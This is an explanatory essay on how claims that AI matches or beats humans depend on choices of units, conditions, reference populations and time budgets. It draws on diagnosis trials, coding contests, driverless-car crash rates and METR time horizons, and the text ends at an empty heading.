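# Mismatched units in claims that AI matches or beats humans

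## What a comparison between AI and people has to specify

Companies, researchers and journalists often report what AI systems can do by comparing them with people. Such a comparison sets an AI system's measured result against a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people. The public usually sees the outcome as a short phrase, such as "human level", "superhuman" or "twice as accurate". The result depends on choices about time, tools, tasks, scoring and people, and a different choice can shrink the gap, widen it or put the other side ahead. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published baselines in *Position* and found that these choices were often poorly documented.

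In a typical claim from medicine, Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases". Readers cannot tell from this what the physicians could look up, whether general physicians normally handle such cases, or how often either side was right. Scores of 90% against 40% would fit the claim, as would 9% against 4%. Sixteen months earlier, King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, had announced a rate of correct diagnosis "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those physicians were 21 generalists working without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

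The Decoder reported a programming result under the headline *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). "Every human" means the 12 finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, who had seven hours to solve five problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system solved all five, including two that no finalist solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The headline alone doesn't show how much computing the system used, or whether contest puzzles resemble most programmers' work.

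Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance. This comparison leaves open which drivers and roads make up the average, and whether people report their crashes as fully as a taxi company has to.

### The parts of a comparison

A comparison has to specify who or what performed on each side. The AI performer is often a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) described a contest system in which several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then revise based on all the attempts. That system's score doesn't measure how well one Gemini model does when it answers once. The human performer may likewise be one person, a team, or an average over many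 people who worked separately.

The *conditions* are the time, tools, information and number of attempts that each side has. The *reference population* is the group of people whose performance stands for "humans", and it varies widely between fields. An AI system that beats the AtCoder finalists has outperformed almost everyone who programs. A self-driving car that crashes less often than the average driver may still crash more often than a sober, attentive one, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers.

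A comparison also has to specify the *task mix*, which is the share of each kind of task in the set used to score both sides. A test of rare diseases and a morning in a family practice both involve diagnosis, but their task mixes have little in common.

A comparison also needs a rule for success and someone or something to apply it. A programming contest can run a submitted program against hidden tests. A diagnosis needs a judge to decide whether "pneumonia" is close enough to the specific type of pneumonia in the answer key. In driving, success means not crashing, so the rule has to define a crash, which might be any contact or only contact that injures someone.

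Medical screening can miss people who have a condition or flag people who don't. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom a test or reader catches, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who are correctly cleared. A reader who flags more scans will usually catch more cancers but also alarm more healthy people. The *operating point* is the chosen balance between missed cases and false alarms, and two equally skilled readers can work at different ones.

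Next, the comparison needs a statistic that summarizes the outcomes, and that statistic needs a *comparison unit*, which specifies what is counted and per what. Examples are correct diagnoses per case and crashed vehicles per million miles. Some statistics for AI use human effort as the unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the horizon at 80% is several times shorter than at 50%.

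The last thing to specify is *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened. On a written test, exposure is the number of questions, and people rarely think about it. It matters much more in driving, because a growing taxi fleet can have more crashes each year even while it becomes safer per mile. A count of crashes without the miles driven is therefore a poor measure of the fleet's safety.

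### Where the numbers come from

The medical figures above come from written case studies. *Critique of impure reason* describes how researchers turned 304 clinicopathological conferences, which are teaching cases published by the New England Journal of Medicine, into an interactive exercise. The doctor or the model asks about the patient's history, orders tests, each with a price, and at some point commits to a final diagnosis. No patient is present, so the exercise measures diagnostic reasoning from text and leaves out whatever a doctor learns by looking at someone.

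Comparisons of AI and human coding use either contests, such as AtCoder's, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic checks. Contests are convenient because the organisers supply the tasks, the time limit and the human scores. With a benchmark, the evaluator usually has to recruit and test programmers separately, and so has to decide whom to recruit and how long to give them.

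Comparisons of human and driverless cars use crash rates rather than test scores. Waymo describes the comparison as "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the driverless cars, and crashes and miles for the human benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, took each count from a different source. The driverless crashes came from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, and the human crashes from state police databases. The driverless miles came from Waymo's own publications, and the human miles from federal highway statistics.

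The driving comparison is weaker than the diagnosis comparison in one respect. The doctors and the diagnosis system worked from the same cases, but no human drove Waymo's trips, so analysts have to match roads, years and definitions of a crash after the fact. The driving comparison is stronger in that its records cover real traffic and real injuries, while a score on written cases indicates how patients would fare only if it carries over to a hospital.

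### One result, several descriptions

Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 cases right and a group of doctors gets 60 of the same 100 right. The AI's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher. It also gives one third more correct answers (80 against 60) and makes half as many errors (20 against 40).

These are three descriptions of one result, and anyone who has the two scores can calculate all three without further testing. If *a* is the AI's share of correct answers and *h* is the people's, the *difference* is *a* − *h*, the *ratio* of correct answers is *a*/*h*, and the ratio of errors is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *h*). Whenever *a* is larger than *h*, the difference is above zero, the ratio of correct answers is above one and the ratio of errors is below one. So for a single pair of scores, the choice among them cannot cause a *reversal*, meaning a change in which side comes out ahead. It can still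 greatly change how large the gap appears, as two more invented pairs show.

| AI and human scores | Difference | AI's correct answers | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | one third more | half as many |
| 98% and 96% | 2 points | about 2% more | half as many |
| 40% and 20% | 20 points | twice as many | one quarter fewer |

An AI that makes "half the errors" people make could score 20 percentage points higher than they do, or only 2. The ratio of errors makes the gap look largest when scores are high, and the ratio of correct answers does when scores are low. Microsoft's "more than twice as accurate" is a ratio of successes and Waymo's "82% fewer" is a ratio of failures, which is one good reason not to use them to judge which AI is further ahead of people. Reporting both the AI's score and the human score solves this problem. Waymo does the equivalent for injury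 crashes by giving the rates per million miles, 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, along with the 82% reduction and the 841 fewer crashes it represents.

A ratio also requires a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Counts of cases and crashes meet this requirement. Contest points meet it less clearly, because organisers decide how many points each problem earns. OpenAI's score of 8,300 is 1.9 times the runner-up's 4,300, but that does not mean the system is 1.9 times as good a programmer.

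A *percentile* gives the share of the reference population that a score beats. The average is enough to calculate a difference or a ratio, but a percentile requires every person's score, or at least the spread of scores. If the scores of the doctors who average 60 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an AI system that scores 80 is at about the 98th percentile. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it is at about the 84th. The AI leads the average doctor by 20 points in both cases, but in the second case about one in six doctors scores higher than the AI.

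Percentiles also fail to distinguish between performances at the top of the scale. OpenAI's system scored 8,300 at AtCoder, but it would still have beaten all twelve finalists with 4,301, so its percentile among them would have been the same. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels based on rarity instead. With a base of ten, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. These levels separate performances that percentiles group together in the top 1%, but they depend on a good estimate of how the whole population would do.

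If the invented doctors had reference works, they might get 70 cases right instead of 60. The AI's lead would then be 10 points, which is one seventh more correct answers or one third fewer errors. The new score can't be calculated from the old one, so someone would have to run the test again, and the second result would answer a different question. Two people who argue over "one third more correct answers" and "half the errors" are describing the same first result in different units. If they argue over whether the doctors should have had the books, they disagree about what the comparison is for.

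*Normalization* is an adjustment meant to make two measurements comparable. Some adjustments are plain arithmetic, such as dividing crashes by miles once both counts exist. Others depend on an outside estimate. An *underreporting correction*, for instance, increases a recorded crash rate to allow for crashes that were never reported. If drivers report 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the recorded human rate has to rise by nearly half, and any error in the estimate of 68 carries over into the comparison. Expressing scores as percentages does not normalize two different tests. Scoring 85% on a science exam and 85% on diagnosis are not equal achievements, so Margondai and colleagues restrict their chart to comparisons within one benchmark.

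### Earlier claims of human parity

The first widely known claim of this kind in image recognition rested on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and get credit if the right label is among their five guesses. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for humans. The human figure came from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which estimated it from a single annotator who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. On 1,500 images the gap is about two photographs, well within chance. A second annotator, with less practice, got 31 of 258 images wrong, while GoogLeNet, the leading program of 2014, missed 15 of the same images. Measured against that annotator, a program had already outperformed a human a year earlier. The 2015 paper also said that its result did not show machine vision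 to be better than human vision in general.

Later work also found problems with the official labels. Many photographs contain several objects, and some categories overlap, so *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) judged the labels an imperfect stand-in for the truth. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) rescored people and models with corrected labels that allow more than one right answer. The newest models beat the best human labeller's 97.4% on the full test, though that labeller did slightly better on objects other than plants and animals. The rescoring therefore confirmed a machine lead on the full test, seven years after one was first announced and with much stronger evidence.

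In 2018, Hassan and colleagues announced that their machine translation system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. By parity they meant that ratings of single sentences showed no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than evidence that the two are equal. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed the same translations to professional translators and asked which of each pair better conveyed the source text. Excluding ties, the raters preferred the human version in 86 of 189 choices between isolated sentences, which was not a significant difference. They preferred it in 104 of 178 choices between whole articles, which was significant. Raters who saw whole articles could notice, for instance, that the machine had given one app three different names in a six-sentence article.

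Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem with the test set, part of which was Chinese text that was itself a translation. When they used only text originally written in Chinese, the evidence was against parity. The result also depended on who judged it. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), professional translators significantly preferred the human versions, but non-experts did not. These studies tested a system that translated one sentence at a time, so they do not show how well a current model that reads the whole article would do.

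## When unequal conditions are a flaw and when they are the point

A headline that an AI system beats doctors may be about *capability* (what the system can do), *replacement* (what would happen if it did the job instead of a doctor), or *assistance* (what would happen if a doctor used it). A test that measures capability fairly can still be misleading about replacement, and neither kind of test predicts how much the system helps a doctor who uses it.

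A test of capability should give both sides the same cases, information and scoring, and neither should lose marks for reasons unrelated to ability, such as an awkward way of entering answers. A test of replacement should use the same patients and measure of success for both sides, but let each work as it would on the job. A doctor would have reference works and colleagues, and an AI system would have its speed, so a test without these advantages wouldn't reflect real practice. A test of assistance should compare people who have the AI with people who don't, and keep everything else equal, including their usual resources and average skill. Random assignment should balance skill between the groups, and the AI's own score isn't needed.

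The same objection can therefore be strong against one claim and weak against another. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy complained that Microsoft's diagnosis study denied physicians the textbooks and colleagues they normally rely on. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI can replace doctors, because the doctors it would replace have those resources. It weakens a claim about capability only if the AI had some equivalent help.

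### The argument for equal conditions

The case for matching conditions in a capability test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A gap between two scores shows a difference in ability only if nothing else explains the gap.
2. Unequal conditions can explain a gap.
3. So anyone who wants to show a difference in ability has to match the conditions.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) supports this reasoning with a distinction from linguistics and psychology. *Competence* is what a person, animal or machine knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense. Infants' clumsiness hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which objects float unsupported.

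A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. After that, it was more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone applies the same test to image-recognition programs, some of which confidently labelled meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel". People would never describe the patterns that way, so critics took the labels as a sign that machine vision is nothing like human vision. But the programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, while people can say whatever they like. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list too, and people's choices matched the program's more often than chance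 would predict. At least part of the apparent difference in vision came from the answer format.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of measuring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Some experimenters, for instance, compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers through Plexiglas. Critics of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI, often complain that the networks need huge numbers of examples, while a child learns about a new toy from one. Buckner replies that ten minutes with a toy gives the child a stream of different views, which the brain replays during sleep, so a fair count of the child's examples might run to tens of thousands.

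### Does the conclusion follow?

The premises support a slightly weaker conclusion, that an evaluator must rule out unequal conditions as the explanation for a gap. Matching the conditions is one way to do that. Another, which Firestone accepts, is to argue that a particular inequality makes no relevant difference. A third is to look at which side the inequality favours. If an AI system without textbooks outscores doctors who have them, the textbooks can't explain its higher score.

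Unequal conditions can explain some gaps, but not all. Firestone's example is a 2018 study in which nine image-recognition networks were trained to judge whether two shapes were the same and scored at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight couldn't explain the result, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so Firestone concluded that the difference was real. The finding applies to one simple kind of network, not to current models.

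Matched conditions don't guarantee a valid result either. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may score well because it had already been exposed to the test's solutions. An evaluator could match the time, tools and instructions and still measure recall.

### Speed, memory and tirelessness

One objection is that the argument treats a machine's real strengths as distortions. An AI system is fast, holds a lot of information at once and doesn't get tired. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that human working memory holds only about four chunks of information and that vigilance falls with fatigue and heavy caseloads. If an evaluator slows the machine down or limits its memory to make the comparison fair, the test may exclude the strengths that make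 the machine worth using. Burnell and colleagues similarly point out that a system that needs six hours to fix a coding bug will probably be far less useful than one that needs a minute.

A defender of equal conditions can grant all of this, because the reason for removing an advantage is to find out what causes the higher score. Firestone mentions programs that defeat the best human players at fast video games while always seeing the whole map and reacting faster than any person could. Winning alone doesn't show that these programs plan better. In a slower game, their lead should shrink if it comes from reaction time and carry over if it comes from planning.

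This reply works for claims about a specific ability, such as planning or diagnostic reasoning, but not for claims about replacement. An employer who installs the system won't slow it down. Tiredness is also a problem, because a one-hour test ends before most people are exhausted. Such a test can match every condition and still miss an advantage the system would have at the end of a night shift. Burnell and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise for speed, which is to measure it separately on every kind of task. They don't count it as a purely mental ability because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

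### Identical conditions can be unequal

Suppose doctors and a chatbot each interview a simulated patient by typing into the same window, with the same instructions and the same rules for the patient's answers. Developers built the chatbot to exchange text, but doctors normally talk to patients and look at them. Burnell and colleagues note that people produce text by moving their hands, whereas an AI system can output it directly. Typing could make doctors ask fewer questions or write shorter answers, which would lower their scores for reasons that have little to do with medical skill.

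Identical conditions can also put the machine at a disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can represent someone else's mistaken belief. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability.

Researchers who study animals have long dealt with this problem by rewarding rats with water and human adults with money, because money doesn't motivate rats. Firestone describes a parallel case in machine vision. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks tested on the same patches got worse gradually, which looked like a basic difference between networks and people. But the experimenters had selected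 the patches for people. When another group let the networks determine the patches, the networks' accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

Someone who favours equal conditions can answer that all this confirms the second premise. Typing is an unequal condition, and the identical window hides it. The evaluator should match the burden on each side, even if that means giving them different tasks.

I think that answer is right, but it requires someone to decide which burdens are irrelevant to the ability. Buckner warns that people can define a competence in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters can look like a disagreement about facts. For example, typing is irrelevant to diagnosis at the bedside but is part of the job in a service that treats patients by text message.

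### The Goh trial

A randomized trial shows how different the answers to the three questions can be. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, through ChatGPT, along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Both groups had an hour to work through up to six written cases, all drawn from real patients and never publicly released.

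For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group an answer came from. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 three times without a physician, using a prompt they had refined beforehand.

| Who answered | Median score per case |
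|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

On assistance, the trial found no clear benefit, with an estimated gain of 2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. On capability, GPT-4 alone outperformed the physicians without it by an estimated 16 points, with an interval of 2 to 30. The physicians' reference works can't explain that lead, since any help they gave went to the physicians.

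The scoring might explain some of it. These percentages are shares of the available points, not of correct diagnoses, and most of the points were for reasoning that the physician had to write out. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024) that people who feel sure of a diagnosis may not bother to explain every step. Writing a long explanation takes a chatbot no effort, so the scoring may have put the physicians at a disadvantage, much as typing did in the example above.

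The trial didn't test whether ChatGPT could replace doctors, because clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and summarized them. Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as support for AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight. A reporter could still have used the table to support either "ChatGPT outperforms doctors" or "ChatGPT doesn't help doctors".

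Physicians with access to a system that scores 92 scored only 76. To benefit fully from the model, a physician has to prompt it well and then believe its answer. Of the 50 physicians in the trial, 29 used chatbots less than once a month or had never used one, and none received training for the trial in how to write prompts. Stanford HAI inferred from the scores that many of those with access had disagreed with the model's diagnosis or had not taken it into account.

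### Later trials of assisted doctors

Later trials have mostly found a benefit on written or simulated cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patient cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

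In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the problem that Goh and colleagues had found. They used the same format, scoring scheme and case descriptions with a new group of 70 physicians, but customized GPT-4 to compare its own assessment with the physician's and comment on where they disagreed. A member of the team also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it after answering, and 75% when they used conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, or 90% according to its abstract, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' performance.

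The large gap between AI alone and AI with a physician can therefore close under different conditions. The trial doesn't show which change closed it, since the prompt, the demonstration and the participants all differed from Goh's. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI's opinion afterwards, so some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again. A second look can't explain the 85%, which came from a separate group.

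Training might help too. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a trial in which 58 physicians in Pakistan took 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Those who then used GPT-4o scored 71%, while those who used conventional online resources scored 43%. Both groups had the training, so the 28-point gap measures the value of access to GPT-4o for trained physicians, not the value of the training.

Less experienced users can gain even more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed rheumatology cases. Their top diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. Physicians gained less in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI tool assisting and 65% without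 it.

The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several forms on physicians reading radiology cases. A standard answer raised accuracy by an estimated 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Assistance can also do harm. Sánchez reports that wrong suggestions misled physicians even after they had been trained to use AI.

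Sánchez concludes that AI hasn't improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but bases this on Goh's trial alone. The review excluded preprints and didn't try to cover every study, and the evidence as a whole is more favourable. Carvalho and colleagues overstate the benefits of collaboration when they say that people and AI together consistently outperform either alone. In Goh's trial the combination did much worse than the AI alone, and in Everett's it did no better.

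These studies all used written or simulated cases, but a trial in Kenya tested assistance with real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI tool in their record system. Clinical officers hold a three-year medical diploma and see patients on their own. The tool used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes, according to Michigan Public (2026). An earlier study at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

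In the new trial, expert reviewers were again more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even 9,347 patients were too few to show whether the tool had a useful benefit or none.

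The officers also didn't always follow the advice. Reviewers looked at 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious type of alert and rated about 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of the cases and not at all in 23%. A capability test would measure only the quality of the advice, but whether anyone acts on it matters just as much for the patient.

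### Matched tests and tests of actual practice

Burnell and colleagues offer one of the clearest recent plans for a capability test. They want to measure ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, by giving AI systems and a broad sample of adults the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. A system's score for each faculty would be its percentile among those adults.

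Burnell and colleagues admit that tools complicate testing. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. But developers increasingly build tools into their systems, and a test without them would be a poor measure of how the product performs. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system and give the human participants the same tools. They also say that their tests can't replace trials in the setting where someone plans to use the system.

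A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Sánchez describes, took almost the opposite approach. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two readers check each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The two arms differed in their tools and in the amount of human work, so the trial can't show whether the AI reads a scan better than a radiologist does. But a health service deciding between the two programmes would be choosing between those same differences. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

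In that trial, the AI replaced people for part of the work and assisted them with the rest. Sánchez also describes a purer case of replacement, in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met targets agreed in advance with the American regulator. The targets were fixed numbers, so the result shows that the system was good enough for the regulator's purpose, but not whether specialists would have done better on the same patients.

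## Time limits, computing budgets and number of attempts

An evaluator who wants to give people and an AI system "the same amount of time" has to decide what to measure. *Clock time* runs from the start of a task to its end. *Human working time* counts only the hours people spend on the task, including any time spent instructing an AI system and checking its output. *Computing cost* is the price of running the system. The *number of attempts* is how many tries each side gets before someone scores the result.

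A person who works alone for two hours does two hours of work, earns two hours of wages and usually makes one attempt. An AI system's owner can run many copies at once, so a two-hour limit does not determine how much work the system does, how much it costs to run or how many attempts it makes.

Suppose a programmer who earns $100 an hour fixes a bug in two hours. Twenty copies of an AI system work on the same bug in parallel for half an hour and cost $3 each. Automatic tests then pick one of the 20 fixes, and a programmer spends half an hour checking it.

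| | Programmer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Human working time | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Computing cost | none | $60 |
| Total cost, with wages | $200 | $110 |
| Attempts | 1 | 20 |

If the evaluator gives both sides the same clock time, the AI system has an hour and a half before the check. It can make 60 attempts in that time, which raises the total cost to $230, more than the programmer's. If the evaluator equalizes total cost instead, the system gets 50 attempts. If the evaluator equalizes the number of attempts, the system gets one, for $3. Someone could describe any of these tests as giving both sides the same budget.

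### RE-Bench and the two-hour lead

In a 2024 comparison by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, whether AI or human experts did better depended on the time limit. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk and colleagues, set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. A score of 0 matched the starting code, and a score of 1 matched a strong solution that the researchers had prepared.

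With two hours each, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents' scores levelled off as time increased, while the experts' scores kept rising.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. They had probably made the easy improvements while the experts were still reading the instructions and getting a first version to run. After that, extra hours helped the experts more than the agents. The factor of four is also partly due to the scoring scale, since an expert who has barely improved the starting code after two hours scores close to zero.

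The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the experts' result was the best of four eight-hour attempts. The budgets were equal in time but not in cost, because the agents were much cheaper to run. With equal spending, the agents could have made many more attempts, and the experts might have needed longer to overtake them.

These results are for agents from 2024. By early 2026, METR's measurements suggested that the best models succeeded more than half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours, so the experts' narrow lead on tasks of that length has probably disappeared.

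METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that also used a fixed budget, but with people on both sides of the comparison. Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

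That budget limits how long people work, but doesn't by itself limit how long the agents run or what they cost. A laboratory with scarce researchers and plenty of computers would care about a speed-up in human working time. The pilot covers one task and compares two models, so it can't show how either group would have done against people without AI.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, expresses the length of a task as the time a person would need, not the time the AI system takes. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

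The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow solvers less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

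Kwa and colleagues gave each agent about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six, with a limit on running time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. The seven RE-Bench problems are scored on a scale, so Kwa and colleagues rated each as an eight-hour task and counted a run as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that is far ahead of people after two hours still fails under this rule unless it reaches that average.

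The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from human time. Kwa and colleagues used a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the *β* and *h* that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, a step from one hour to two counts the same as a step from four to eight.

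For an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2, the formula gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, one fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues also found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A manager who needs dependable work would quote a much shorter horizon than a researcher who wants to know what the same system can sometimes do.

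Human time is an appealing unit because it lets us compare very different kinds of task in what *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls "a common currency". But the same paper points out that the time a task takes people doesn't consistently match its difficulty for AI. AI systems fail at some simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve in seconds, and quickly solve other problems that would take people an extremely long time.

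Even within software, multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line link between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 30-minute task in this collection is therefore not much harder than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

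### The latest horizons

| Model | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (April 2025) | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about one work week |

These values come from successive versions of the task collection, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but version changes can't explain growth this large. Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the horizon doubled every seven months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The GPT-6 Astra value comes from the same source.

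A work week here means roughly 40 hours of human work, not seven days of running time. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, since a person can't work around the clock. The hours also have to belong to one connected piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or a thousand copies of a model could each do one.

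The longest horizons are also the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from less than one working day to more than one working week. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task collection had few very long tasks and that the model already succeeded at most of the ones it had. METR (2026) had made the same point about the collection in January, and later warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

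METR responded by adding harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results in November. The added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but those lengths are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had also used an expert's estimate for 29% of the earlier tasks because it had no valid human times for them. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task would be expensive, but without such runs, a claim that an AI system can do a month of human work depends on someone's estimate of how long the work takes.

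### People who didn't finish

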